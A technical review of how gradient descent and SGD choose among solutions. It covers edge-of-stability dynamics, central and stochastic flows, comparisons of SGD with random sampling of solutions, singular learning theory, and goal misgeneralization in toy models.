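Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023) gave the explanation in *Self-Stabilization*, and Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, present it in a short form. Suppose gradient descent bounces back and forth around a point w̄, along the direction u of greatest curvature. When its displacement from w̄ is x, the gradient is

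∇L(w̄ + xu) = ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S + …,

where S is the sharpness at w̄ and ∇S is the direction in which the sharpness rises fastest. The term xSu changes sign with x and drives the oscillation. The term ½x²∇S comes from the third derivatives of the loss, and it has the same sign on both sides of the valley. Each step moves against the gradient, so this term always pushes the parameters towards lower sharpness, and the push grows with the square of the oscillation.

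The result is a feedback loop. Progressive sharpening carries S above 2/η, and the oscillation grows until it lowers S faster than sharpening raises it. Once S falls below 2/η, the oscillation dies down and S can rise again.

A loss with two parameters shows the loop at work. It is a simplified version of an example from Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*:

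L = ½yx² − εy.

The floor of the valley is the line x = 0, the curvature across it is y, and a slight slope ε draws the parameters towards larger y, where the valley is sharper. One step of gradient descent changes them to

x → (1 − ηy)x and y → y + η(ε − ½x²).

With η = 0.3, the stability limit is y = 6.67. At y = 7, each step multiplies x by −1.1. With ε = 0.01, y rises as long as |x| is below 0.14 and falls once |x| is above it. Small cycles around the limit take about 150 steps. Gradient flow along the floor would let y rise forever. (So would gradient descent if it started at exactly x = 0, because it would never begin to oscillate. Berthier's full example has a slight slope along x as well, and an x³ term that damps the cycles as in real networks.)

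This explains what happens near the limit, but not why training gets there. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, offers a simple accounting argument. Let dₖ be the kth step and rₖ a weighted average of the curvature along it. The loss then changes by −½‖dₖ‖²(2/η − rₖ) at each step. Adding this up over the run gives

‖d₀‖²(2/η − r₀) + … + ‖d_K₋₁‖²(2/η − r_K₋₁) = 2(L₀ − L_K).

The loss can fall only by a finite amount, so the right-hand side stays bounded as long as the loss doesn't diverge. If the sum of the squared step lengths keeps growing, the average curvature along the steps must approach 2/η. The argument doesn't apply to a run whose steps shrink so fast that this sum stays small, and such a run can finish with curvature well below 2/η.

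### Central flows

The path of an oscillating optimizer is erratic, but Cohen and colleagues argue that its average over a short stretch of training is much easier to predict. Over such a stretch x averages to zero, while x² averages to some variance σ². The averaged parameters then follow

dw/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S],

where one unit of time is one step. Cohen and colleagues call this equation a central flow. They find σ² by requiring the sharpness to stay at 2/η once it has arrived there. The slope of the loss raises the sharpness at the rate η⟨∇S, −∇L⟩, and the oscillation lowers it at the rate ½ησ²‖∇S‖². The two balance when

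σ² = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ / ‖∇S‖².

In the valley example, σ² is 2ε, or 0.02, so the typical displacement is 0.14. The central flow climbs to y = 6.67 and stays there. When several eigenvalues reach the limit together, σ² becomes a covariance matrix, and a small optimisation problem at each moment determines its entries.

While the sharpness S is below 2/η, the central flow is the same as gradient flow. Once S reaches 2/η, the central flow follows only the part of the downhill direction that doesn't raise S. The learning rate η therefore sets the speed of training and also confines training to the region where S is at most 2/η.

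Cohen and colleagues tested the central flow on a vision transformer, an image classifier, which they trained on part of CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01. The sharpness reached the limit at around step 2,900, and from then on gradient flow moved steadily away from the true parameters, while the central flow stayed close to them. A second eigenvalue reached the limit at around step 3,600. The central flow also predicted the variance of the oscillation in each unstable direction and the smoothed training loss. Barrett and Dherin's small-η correction improved slightly on gradient flow below the limit but failed once the sharpness reached it.

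Tracking the parameters is a much stricter test than matching a loss curve, because the parameters determine the network's output on every input. Cohen and colleagues report that the outputs along the flow approximated the time-averaged outputs of gradient descent very well. But there is no formula for the endpoint, so predicting it means simulating the flow from the same starting point, which takes more computation than the training run itself.

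The flow was accurate on several architectures, with some exceptions. Its accuracy fell as the learning rate grew. On some problems, higher-order terms caused it to predict the wrong oscillation size, and the error accumulated over the run. Large spikes in the loss could also make it inaccurate. Both problems were more common with cross-entropy than with squared error.

### Separated timescales and Edge Flow

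The derivation of the central flow is informal, and Berthier asked in what limit it would become exact. Berthier writes the loss as g + εh, where g forms a valley with a level floor and εh adds a slight slope along it, and lets ε shrink. This amounts to making the valley sharper while reducing the learning rate η, keeping the product of sharpness and η fixed. Letting η go to zero on a fixed loss doesn't work, because the sharpness would then never reach 2/η.

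Three timescales separate as ε falls. In the valley example, x changes sign at every step. A small cycle of the feedback loop takes about 150 steps at ε = 0.01 and 1,500 at ε = 0.0001, while the climb from y = 5 to the limit takes about 560 steps at the larger ε and 56,000 at the smaller. The cycles therefore become short compared with the climb, and their size shrinks like √ε, leaving the central flow.

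Berthier calls the derivation formal, meaning that it matches terms of the same order in ε but doesn't prove that gradient descent converges to the flow. The derivation also assumes that the limiting path stays where the sharpness is at most 2/η, and Berthier notes that artificial examples can violate this.

Because the central flow averages over whole cycles, it misses the overshoot when the sharpness first crosses the limit. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, keeps the size of the oscillation as a variable with its own equation:

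dw̄/dt = −½[∇L(w̄ + xu) + ∇L(w̄ − xu)] and dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x.

A third equation turns u towards the direction of greatest curvature. Because x takes time to grow, S overshoots 2/η and then settles in shrinking oscillations, as it does under gradient descent. The equations do not fix S at 2/η in advance.

Marion compared the two flows on a small convolutional network with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Their loss curves were almost identical, and in parameter space the flows stayed closer to each other than either did to gradient descent, even though only Edge Flow reproduced the overshoot. The details of the swings therefore seem to have little effect on where training goes in the long run, at least in this network. Edge Flow also takes less computation to simulate than the other flow. Its coarsest form needs about three times as much as gradient descent.

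The equations also separate two effects of the finite step. When Marion solved them with smaller numerical steps but kept the limit at 2/η, the loss no longer spiked at the onset of the edge of stability, but the sharpness still stabilised. The spike comes from taking a sharp turn in large steps, and the feedback loop stabilises the sharpness without it.

### Stochastic learning flow

Central flows and Edge Flow cover only full-batch training. Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, derived equations that include minibatches. Imagine many runs that start from the same parameters and draw different minibatches. Let m be the average of their parameters and C the covariance, which describes how far the runs spread out in each direction. (C is a property of the parameters here, not of the gradients.) To first order in η, the average moves downhill on an effective loss,

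L + ½Tr(CH),

where H is the Hessian at m and the slope is taken with C held fixed. The added term multiplies the curvature in each direction by the variance of the runs in that direction, so it pushes the average towards flatter regions.

Earlier results fit this form. If all the spread lies along the sharpest direction, the effective loss is that of the central flow. Under label noise with small steps, the added term is the penalty on tr(H) that causes the drift of label noise SGD. Overshooting and gradient noise both steer training towards flat regions through this term, but they produce the spread in different ways.

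The equation for C contains the finite step. Take one direction with curvature λ, gradient noise of variance D, and for now the same curvature in every minibatch. Then C changes at the rate

−2λC + ηλ²C + ηD,

apart from a small correction for measuring change over a whole step. The SDE model has −2λC and ηD but lacks ηλ²C. With that term, the spread shrinks when λ is below 2/η and grows when λ is above it. If the curvature also varies between minibatches, with variance Γ, the rate gains a further term ηΓC, which an SDE with position-dependent noise also has. Setting the rate to zero gives SGD's exact long-run variance in the example of Ignashin and colleagues, which both SDEs got wrong.

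For full-batch training, Schmid and Murray combined this equation with one for the sharpness S. The two equations have a steady state with nonzero oscillation only at S = 2/η, so the edge of stability follows from them rather than having to be imposed, as it is in the central flow.

### Tests on ensembles of networks

Schmid and Murray first trained 800 copies of a two-layer linear network with eight parameters from the same starting point. At large learning rates and small batch sizes, their equations predicted the average loss and the direction of the average update far better than gradient flow did. The equations also correctly predicted when the spread between copies would rise and fall as the network learned each part of the task. But they overestimated the peaks in this spread, and the overestimate grew as the distribution of the parameters became more skewed.

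The second test used a nonlinear network with 4,753 parameters, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Schmid and Murray followed 256 copies of one partly trained network for 200 steps. The equations predicted the average parameters to within sampling error. At low and intermediate noise, they also predicted the total variance to within 10%, over a range in which the variance changed a hundredfold. Leaving out the covariance raised the error in the average parameters by only about 4% to 13%, with the largest effect at the smallest of the three batch sizes.

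With batches of 128 or fewer, the predictions began to fail. The equations assume that the copies are roughly Gaussian distributed, but their losses developed a heavy-tailed distribution, which a mean and a covariance describe poorly. At a batch size of 32, some copies diverged.

These tests compare the new equations with gradient flow and with a version that omits the covariance, but not with an SDE, so they can't show how much of the improvement comes from the finite-step term. The equations also track the spread around a single path. Schmid and Murray point out that two moments can't describe training runs that separate and settle in different minima, which is the case that matters most for selection.

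In a one-parameter example, full-batch gradient descent settled in a sharp local minimum at η = 0.01 and escaped to a broader, deeper one at η = 0.1. The equations correctly became unstable at the sharp minimum, but their variance then grew without limit, so Schmid and Murray had to restart them from the simulated runs after the escape. The equations can therefore show that a minimum is unstable without predicting where training goes next.

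### Why SGD levels off below 2/η

Liao and colleagues extended the self-stabilization argument to explain why SGD's full-batch sharpness levels off below 2/η. Their formula is

ΔS = ηβσ²/(4α),

with the following quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ΔS | the gap between 2/η and the average sharpness under SGD |
| α | the rate at which the slope of the loss raises the sharpness, −⟨∇L, ∇S⟩ |
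| β | the squared length of ∇S, leaving out its part along the sharpest direction |
| σ² | the variance of the minibatch gradient along the sharpest direction |

For the feedback loop to cancel progressive sharpening, the average of x² has to be 2α/β, whatever produces the oscillation. In full-batch training, only overshooting can sustain the oscillation, so the sharpness must be at the limit of 2/η. Under SGD, noise adds η²σ² to the average of x² at every step, where σ² is the variance of the gradient. The oscillation would grow too large unless each step also shrank it, which happens only if the sharpness is below 2/η. When the sharpness is ΔS below 2/η, each step removes a fraction 2ηΔS of x², and setting this decrease equal to the increase from noise gives the formula.

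In the valley example, α is 0.01 and β is 1. Gradient noise with a variance of 0.01 would lower the plateau by 0.075, from 6.67 to 6.59.

At a batch size of 50, the measured gap was about 17 in the fully connected network and 71 in the convolutional one. The product βσ² tracked the gap across batch sizes. Liao and colleagues couldn't test the formula's prediction of the gap's absolute size, because α has to be measured on a smooth reference path, and on the actual path it was often negative. The formula also applies only when training reaches the edge. With cross-entropy on the same small dataset, the convolutional network's sharpness peaked at around 95 and fell to around 15, regardless of batch size.

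### Gradient variance or varying curvature

The formula attributes the whole gap to gradient variance and leaves the stability limit itself at 2/η. But variation in curvature between minibatches lowers the limit, as it did in the earlier one-parameter examples, and Schmid and Murray estimate by how much. If the curvature along the sharpest direction varies between single examples with variance κ times its squared mean, the limit for batches of size B becomes approximately

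2/(η(1 + κ/B)).

A further term, from the link between gradient noise and third derivatives, changed the result by less than 1% in the network they tested.

They checked the formula by displacing copies of a small network slightly along the sharpest direction and measuring how much the displacement grew over one SGD step. The measured limits agreed with the predicted ones, but a single step can't show where the sharpness settles over a long run. Above this limit, the variance across runs diverges, but a typical run can remain bounded up to a higher limit. Schmid and Murray leave open where SGD ends up between the two limits.

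The two explanations are compatible. If the balance used by Liao and colleagues also includes a curvature variance Γ between minibatches, each step adds η²Γx² to the average of x², and for small gaps the result is

ΔS ≈ ηβσ²/(4α) + ηΓ/2.

The size of each part is still unknown. Changing the batch size can't separate them, since σ² and Γ are both inversely proportional to B. Changing the learning rate is more informative because, with everything else fixed, it affects the two parts in opposite ways. The gradient-variance part grows in proportion to η, while the curvature part shrinks as 1/η, because Γ is proportional to the squared curvature and the curvature at the edge is about 2/η. Liao and colleagues found that the gap shrank from 4.3 at η = 0.005 to 2.3 at η = 0.02, which they attribute to changes in α and β. Curvature variation would shrink the gap even without such changes, though κ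 could also depend on η.

The noise-substitution tests of Andreyev and Beneventano also seem to support curvature variation, since only random weights on the training examples reproduced the lower plateau. However, the Gaussian noise that failed to reproduce it lacked SGD's correlations between parameters, which also changes σ². If SGD's noise moved 10,000 parameters together by equal amounts, making their noise independent would cut the variance along that shared direction by a factor of 10,000. The formula of Liao and colleagues would then also predict almost no gap. Schmid and Murray tentatively suggest that substitutes for SGD fail because they lack finite-step terms, but Andreyev and Beneventano's runs took full-sized steps.

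Measuring κ would be a quick first check. If curvature variation alone produced the gaps at a batch size of 50, κ would have to be about 4.5 in the fully connected network and 27 in the convolutional one.

A decisive experiment would train with each kind of noise separately. Let w̄ be a running average of the parameters over enough recent steps to smooth out the oscillation, and let ξ(w) be the noise of a random minibatch at w. One run would follow the full gradient at w plus ξ(w̄). This keeps SGD's gradient variance, with all its correlations, but the noise no longer changes as the parameters swing across the valley, so the curvature is the same at every step. A second run would follow the full gradient at w plus ξ(w) − ξ(w̄), which removes the gradient variance at the centre and leaves the variation in curvature. The convolutional network would suit this experiment best because its gap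 of 71 is easy to detect.

If the first run reproduced SGD's plateau, gradient variance would be enough to explain it, and an equation could treat the noise as constant over each oscillation. If only the second run did, the equation would need noise that grows with distance from the centre of the valley. If each run lowered the sharpness part of the way, one could measure σ² and Γ to test whether the two reductions add up as the combined formula predicts.

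## Comparisons between SGD and random sampling of solutions

The equations so far describe how noise and finite steps steer training among solutions that fit the data equally well. This steering matters little if nearly all of those solutions do well on new data, because a method with no preference among them would usually find a good one. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) proposed this explanation, which they call the volume hypothesis, in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*.

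Studies can compare SGD directly with random sampling by drawing parameters at random and keeping those that fit the training data, which selects solutions in proportion to their volume in parameter space. With squared error, the exact fits form a surface with no volume, so a random draw has zero probability of landing on it. Most of these studies therefore use classification, where a network fits an example if it picks the right class.

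### SGD as a Bayesian sampler

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compares two probabilities for each function f that fits a training set S. P_SGD(f|S) is the probability that SGD ends at f. P_B(f|S) is the probability of getting f by drawing parameters from SGD's initial distribution and keeping only draws that fit S. This is the posterior of a Bayesian learner whose prior is that initial distribution. P_B doesn't depend on the learning rate or batch size, so if the two probabilities always agreed, gradient noise would have no effect on the learned function.

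In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons learned from 10,000 images to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Mingard and colleagues identified each function by its answers on 100 test images, which allows about 10³⁰ functions. They trained the network a million times, stopping each run once the network classified every training image correctly. They could not wait for randomly drawn networks to fit 10,000 images, so they took a million samples from a Gaussian process, which describes random networks of infinite width.

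| | SGD | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Average test error | 1.88% | 1.61% |
| Probability on functions that both methods found | 97.70% | 99.96% |

A few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under either SGD or random sampling. For these functions, the two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten.

The overlap is less surprising than it would seem given the roughly 10³⁰ possible functions. Both methods misclassified fewer than two of the 100 images on average. If their errors were confined to the same ten images, both methods would choose among the same 1,024 functions, however differently they searched. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different images were nearly independent, so agreement on functions is mostly agreement on how often each image is misclassified. This is still good evidence that random sampling predicts which images SGD-trained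 networks tend to misclassify.

The posterior is the same at every batch size and learning rate, so it can't explain why test error changes with them. With cross-entropy loss and the Adam optimizer, test error rose from 1.13% at a batch size of 32 to 2.67% at 512, and quadrupling the learning rate at 512 lowered it to 2.14%. With squared error, larger batches generalised better. A theory that noise selects the solution would have to explain both trends.

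The match also depends on clean training labels. After Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the labels, SGD's average test error was 13.4%, compared with 5.80% for random sampling. Functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the posterior but only 24.3% of SGD's probability, so SGD found nearly all the functions that were likely under the posterior, along with many unlikely ones. They attribute the weaker match to smaller differences in volume between functions, which let other factors have more influence on which functions SGD finds.

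No theorem explains the match. Smith and Le showed that SGD would sample the posterior if its noise were constant, equal in all directions and of a specific strength, which is ησ² = 2/N in the Langevin model with N examples. Mandt and colleagues tuned SGD's settings to approximate the posterior, but only around a single optimum. Neither result covers runs that stop as soon as they fit the training data perfectly. Mingard and colleagues argue heuristically, without assuming equilibrium, that if one function takes up vastly more volume in parameter space than another, training probably reaches it from many more starting points.

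### Networks found by guessing

Chiang and colleagues sampled solutions directly with a method they call guess-and-check, which redraws every parameter uniformly between −1 and 1 until the network fits the training set. They used a LeNet with more than 10,000 parameters to distinguish two classes from MNIST or CIFAR-10, with 2 to 32 training examples. Larger sets take too many guesses, since a classifier that picks labels at random would fit 32 examples about once in four billion tries. The network was large enough that it could fit its training set and still misclassify all 10,000 test images.

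Chiang and colleagues found that randomly guessed networks reached test accuracy similar to that of SGD-trained networks only when the two had similar training loss, computed after rescaling the weights to a standard size. They acknowledge that SGD does much better without that restriction, because guessing mostly finds solutions with higher loss.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the similarity between SGD and guessing to the starting weights. They produced 2,000 LeNets with each method, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With weights between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy and guessing averaged 82.8%. With a standard choice of smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3% and guessing hardly changed. Large weights produce large outputs, so the cross-entropy loss and its gradient almost vanish once every training example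 is classified correctly. SGD then stops near the first solution it finds. The overall scale of the weights doesn't affect guessing because it doesn't change which class a ReLU network predicts.

Peleg and Hein also ran SGD from randomly sampled networks that already fitted the data, and test accuracy improved in almost all cases. In this experiment, therefore, good solutions took up only a small part of the volume of solutions that fit the data, and training moved towards them.

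This movement need not come from noise. Peleg and Hein link the improvement to larger margins, meaning greater distances between the examples and the decision boundary. In linear classification, gradient descent without noise converges to the solution with the largest margin. An SDE might therefore succeed in this experiment because of its drift alone. Comparing SGD with full-batch training from the same starting weights would show how much the noise adds.

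### More data, wider networks and deeper networks

Guessing can't reach larger training sets, so Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, estimated the volumes by another method. They used networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either 1 or −1, and estimated g(A, Q), the number of networks with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. A random walk flips a few weights at a time and accepts a move to accuracies (A′, Q′) with probability

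min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)),

based on the current estimate of g. Each visit to a pair of accuracies raises its estimate, which discourages the walk from returning there. Once the walk visits all pairs about equally often, the estimates are close to the true relative counts.

On ten-class image tasks with 30, 300 and 600 training examples, SGD's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. This helps reconcile Peleg and Hein's result with a study of larger training sets, in which typical random solutions often matched or beat well-tuned SGD. It also fits Mingard and colleagues' finding that SGD agreed more closely with the posterior as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 examples. But 600 examples is still a small training set, and networks with two-valued weights may not be representative.

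Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, started from a trained network and measured the volume of its neighbourhood. Overfitted networks that generalised badly had smaller neighbourhoods, as the volume hypothesis predicts. The volume also shrank during language-model training, a sign that the model was learning more complex behaviour.

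The effect of network size is less clear. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, SGD improved with width, while guessing stayed about the same. Greater depth made guessing worse and either hurt SGD or left it unchanged. In contrast, *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) found that typical random solutions of a small network generalised better as its depth increased.

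*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander et al., 2025) studies matrix factorisation, in which the network is a product of matrices and has to recover a low-rank matrix from partial information. It proves that the generalisation of randomly sampled solutions falls to chance as the network gets wider but improves as it gets deeper.

A 2 × 2 matrix shows why. If the network has width 1, the entry in row i and column j is aᵢbⱼ, so three entries determine the fourth: x₂₂ = x₁₂x₂₁/x₁₁. In a very wide network, each entry is a sum of many random products, so the four entries are almost independent and knowing three barely helps predict the fourth. Depth has the opposite effect because one direction comes to dominate in a product of many random matrices, which makes the result close to rank 1 again. This helps here because the correct matrix has low rank, but it could do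 harm on other tasks.

### Why a random fit can generalise

A counting argument shows what the volume hypothesis requires. Suppose a random network computes the correct function with probability p. A network with an error rate above ε fits n random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ < e^(−εn). The correct function always fits, so the networks that fit have total probability at least p. On average, the share of them with error above ε is therefore at most e^(−εn)/p. If p is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, 10,000 examples are enough to keep about 99% of the networks that fit below an error of 7%. Finding such a network by random guessing could take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ tries, but the bound doesn't depend on search time.

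*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to large networks when a much narrower network can compute the correct function. The large network can contain the narrow one in a huge number of ways, because many of its other weights can take any value. This makes p far larger than the network's size would suggest.

Their argument needs weights that take only a limited set of values. With continuous weights, an exact copy of the narrow network has probability zero. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, instead measure the volume of networks that behave almost like the small one, which requires the small network to tolerate slight changes in every weight. If it has width w and depth d, and the large network has width W and depth D, a random fit errs on at most a fraction of order

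wdWD/n

of new inputs, up to logarithmic factors. With w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 300,000, while the large network has about 9 million parameters.

Madhow and Wang also prove that a random fit can generalise when some training labels are wrong, even though it has to reproduce those labels. If a fraction q of the labels is wrong, the error bound approaches order Wq for large, deep networks with enough data. At W = 1,000, the bound is informative only if fewer than about one label in a thousand is wrong.

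These bounds are compatible with the matrix results. Madhow and Wang's bound grows with W, so for a fixed n and large enough W it guarantees nothing and doesn't rule out guessing falling to chance. The bound also grows with D, but the actual error can fall while an upper bound on it rises. None of these theorems involves an optimizer, so they show that good generalisation is possible without a bias from SGD, but they don't rule out that SGD has one.

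### The free energy and the local learning coefficient

Guess-and-check rejects every parameter setting that doesn't fit the training data perfectly. A Bayesian learner instead weights each setting by its prior probability times exp(−nL), where L is the average negative log-probability of the n training labels. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes where this weighting concentrates when n is large and the loss has flat or intersecting sets of minima, as in neural networks.

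The local learning coefficient λ is the volume exponent from Wang and Zhu's escape formula. Near a solution, the volume of parameters with an excess loss below s shrinks like s^λ, up to logarithmic factors. At an ordinary minimum with d parameters, each parameter can move a distance of order √s, so λ = d/2. Flat directions add nothing to λ, and a direction in which the loss rises like x⁴ adds only ¼. λ is ½ everywhere on the hyperbola of the two-parameter network, so it doesn't distinguish (1, 1) from (2, ½).

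The total weight of a region comes mostly from parameters whose loss is within about 1/n of the lowest loss there. Their volume is roughly n^(−λ), so the region's weight is about exp(−nL) × n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this weight is the free energy,

F ≈ nL + λ log n,

and the learner favours the region where F is lowest. For an ordinary minimum, this is half the usual Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for choosing between statistical models.

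Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.11 and λ = 20, and a complex one has L = 0.10 and λ = 50. Ignoring constants, their free energies are:

| Training examples | Simple solution | Complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 248 | 445 |
| 10,000 | 1,284 | 1,461 |
| 100,000 | 11,230 | 10,576 |

At 10,000 examples the simple solution has a higher loss than the complex one, but the learner favours it by a factor of about e¹⁷⁶. The preference reverses abruptly at around 31,000 examples, because each additional thousand examples multiplies the odds of the complex solution by about 8,000.

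By the same formula, adding one example raises F by about L + λ/n, which is the expected loss on that example for a learner confined to that region. At 10,000 examples, this is 0.112 for the simple solution and 0.105 for the complex one. The simple solution still has the lower free energy, even though the complex one already predicts better, because free energy adds up the losses on all earlier predictions and the complex solution predicted worse when there were few examples. A preference for simplicity therefore does not always select the solution that generalises best.

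### Whether SGD prefers singular solutions

The Bayesian theorems do not cover SGD. Their free energy contains neither a learning rate nor a batch size, and a training run follows one path instead of weighting regions by volume. The Langevin model partly connects the two, because its Gibbs distribution has the same form with 1/T in place of n. At low temperatures the model therefore also favours a small λ among perfect fits, but only at equilibrium, which training may never reach.

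Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, try to correct the posterior for how easily SGD can reach each region. They describe late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which the distance travelled grows as

t^(d_s/(2λ)).

The spectral dimension d_s measures how fast the volume explored by SGD grows. In Brownian motion, distance grows as time to the power ½. In a language model with a million parameters, λ was 32 and d_s was 21.4, which gives an exponent of about 0.33. Moving twice as far therefore took about eight times as long, compared with four times as long in Brownian motion. The power law fitted several models closely, but Hennick and De Baerdemacker calculated d_s from the measured displacement, so the fit is evidence for a power law but not for the proposed link between its exponent and λ.

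Their theory predicts a steady state in which the density within a region is proportional to exp(−L/D), where

D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s)

and ξ is the length scale over which they average the motion. Raising SGD's density to the power nD and multiplying by the prior should then give the Bayesian posterior.

To test this, they trained many small networks to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points and sorted the solutions into clusters. SGD's solutions tended to have low λ, but they fell in one cluster more often than the approximate posterior predicted. After the correction, the two distributions almost agreed, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of mismatch that is zero for identical distributions) of 0.009.

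This is weak support for the theory, because Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose ξ by checking how well the theory matched SGD's distribution. The chosen value, 0.5, also fits poorly with their interpretation. They describe diffusion as faster where λ is small, but for a fixed d_s the formula implies this only if ξ is above 1. The theory also assumes large batches and an approximate steady state.

Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studied movement along zero-loss sets without assuming equilibrium. The earlier theorem about slow drift required the zero-loss set to be a smooth manifold, but Larsson allows it to cross itself or change dimension. In one example, a network multiplies its input by x²y and is trained to output 0 when the input is 1. Its loss, ½x⁴y², is zero on both axes. Away from the crossing, λ is ½ on the x-axis and ¼ on the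 y-axis, so the y-axis is more singular.

When the Langevin process starts on the x-axis, noise keeps pushing y slightly away from zero, and the resulting slope pulls x towards the crossing with an average drift of −2/x. This pull grows without limit near the crossing. In the limit of small learning rates, the process reaches the crossing in a finite time and then stays on the y-axis. The average time from x = 1 is ½ in Larsson's time units, where one unit is 1/η² steps. With noise of variance 2 in each direction and η = 0.01, this is about 5,000 steps.

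For general analytic losses, Larsson divided the zero-loss set into parts with the same type of singularity. The theorem identifies a candidate limiting motion on each part. This motion can leave the part only at more singular points (or at the edge of the region under study). This suggests that the process ends in the most singular part it can reach by moving continuously along the zero-loss set, whereas a Bayesian learner would favour the most singular solution anywhere in the set. Larsson has not proved that the Langevin process converges to the limiting motion, or shown how the motions on different parts join up. The theorem does not cover ReLU networks because their losses are not analytic.

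The theorem also requires constant noise of equal strength in every direction. In the x²y example, label noise of size δ acts only perpendicular to the x-axis. The limiting equation for label noise SGD is then dx/dt = −δ²x³, so x also moves towards the crossing, but ever more slowly, and never reaches it. With δ = 1, x takes about 50 units of time to go from 1 to 0.1, or about 500,000 steps at η = 0.01. Without label noise, SGD doesn't move along the axis.

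## Equal training loss, different behaviour on new data

In Larsson's x²y example, drift along the zero-loss set doesn't change the network's behaviour, because the network outputs 0 for every input when its parameters lie on either axis. Other networks can fit the training data with either of two rules that give different outputs when the inputs differ from the training data. If a trained network behaves competently on such inputs but follows the unintended rule, the failure is called misgeneralization.

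### The coin game

In the standard example, Langosco and colleagues (2022) rewarded a video game agent for collecting a coin that always sat at the right end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent still ran to the right. "Go right" and "go to the coin" had earned the same reward throughout training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical parallel in which a pneumonia classifier learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray.

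In September 2026, Levine posed an open problem about a one-dimensional version of the coin game. A two-layer network learns to imitate optimal play by gradient descent on the logistic loss, and the coin's position is random in a fraction ε of training episodes. The problem is to find the probability, over random starting weights, that the trained network goes right in a state where the two rules lead to different moves. The answer should depend on ε, the network's width and how the game is encoded as numbers.

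For linear policies, the input encoding determines the behaviour on new data, and the starting weights don't affect it. Suppose the input is a constant c followed by 1 if the coin is to the right and −1 if it is to the left. If the coin is always to the right during training, every input is (c, 1), and gradient descent only adds multiples of (c, 1) to the weights. Under the logistic loss the weights keep growing, so the starting weights become negligible and the final weights are nearly proportional to (c, 1). When the coin is on the left, the policy's score for going right is then proportional to c² − 1, so it goes right if c is above 1 and towards the coin if c is below 1.

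Levine notes that, under certain conditions, the standard infinite-width limits give the same answer as linear policies. The problem is open at finite width for every ε, even for a network with two hidden neurons and a coin that never moves. Its difficulty does not come from noise, because the problem concerns gradient descent without minibatches.

### An illustration with two features

The next example is only an illustration and can be solved by hand. Every training input is (2, 1), the correct answer is always 1, and the network's output for an input (x₁, x₂) is x₁u₁² + x₂u₂². On the training input this is 2u₁² + u₂², so the weights (u₁, u₂) that fit the data perfectly form an ellipse. The network can fit the data using the first feature, the second or any mixture.

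Take half the squared error as the loss and let r be the output minus 1. Gradient flow obeys

du₁/dt = −4ru₁ and du₂/dt = −2ru₂,

so whenever u₂ grows by a factor s, u₁ grows by s². If both start at 0.01, then u₁ = 100u₂² throughout. Combining this with 2u₁² + u₂² = 1 gives 2u₁² = 0.993 and u₂² = 0.007. The first feature therefore supplies about 99% of the output. With η = 0.01, gradient descent gets there in fewer than 200 steps and stops. All the training examples are identical, so there is no minibatch noise to move the parameters any further.

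Label noise does move them. As in the earlier small models, it pushes the parameters towards a lower trace of the Hessian. If p is the first feature's share of the output, the trace on the ellipse is 4 + 4p, which is lowest when the network relies entirely on the second feature. The discrete steps show the same drift. Each step multiplies u₁ by 1 − 4ηr and u₂² by

(1 − 2ηr)² = 1 − 4ηr + 4η²r²,

where r now includes the label noise. The ratio u₁/u₂² therefore shrinks by a fraction of about 4η²r² per step, whatever the sign of r. With η = 0.01 and label noise of ±1, this gives:

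| Training | First feature's share | Output for (2, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 99% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Label noise, 11,500 steps | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Label noise, 18,000 steps | 1% | 0.01 | 0.99 |

All three networks give the correct answer on the training input, apart from small fluctuations while the noise is on. With label noise of ±0.1, the same drift would take a hundred times as many steps.

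The choice of equation matters as much as the length of training. For small η, the SDE model with the correct Σ predicts the same drift as SGD, while the Langevin model predicts no preference between the features in the long run. The Langevin model's Gibbs distribution depends only on 2u₁² + u₂², so it is uniform around the ellipse once u₁ is rescaled to make the ellipse a circle. The first feature's share therefore exceeds one half with probability exactly ½. The local learning coefficient is ½ everywhere on the ellipse, so the Bayesian preference for simpler solutions doesn't favour either feature.

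The outcome also depends on the scale of the inputs and on the starting weights. If the training input were (1, 2), the two features would swap roles. With (1, 1), every step would multiply u₁ and u₂ by the same factor, so neither the slope nor the noise would change their ratio. Without noise, starting both weights at 0.5 instead of 0.01 lowers the first feature's share from 99% to about 70%.

Label noise corrects the rule that gradient flow found if the second feature is the intended one, but if the first is intended, it slowly replaces a correct rule with a wrong one without any visible change in the training loss. Nothing in this setup determines which feature is intended.

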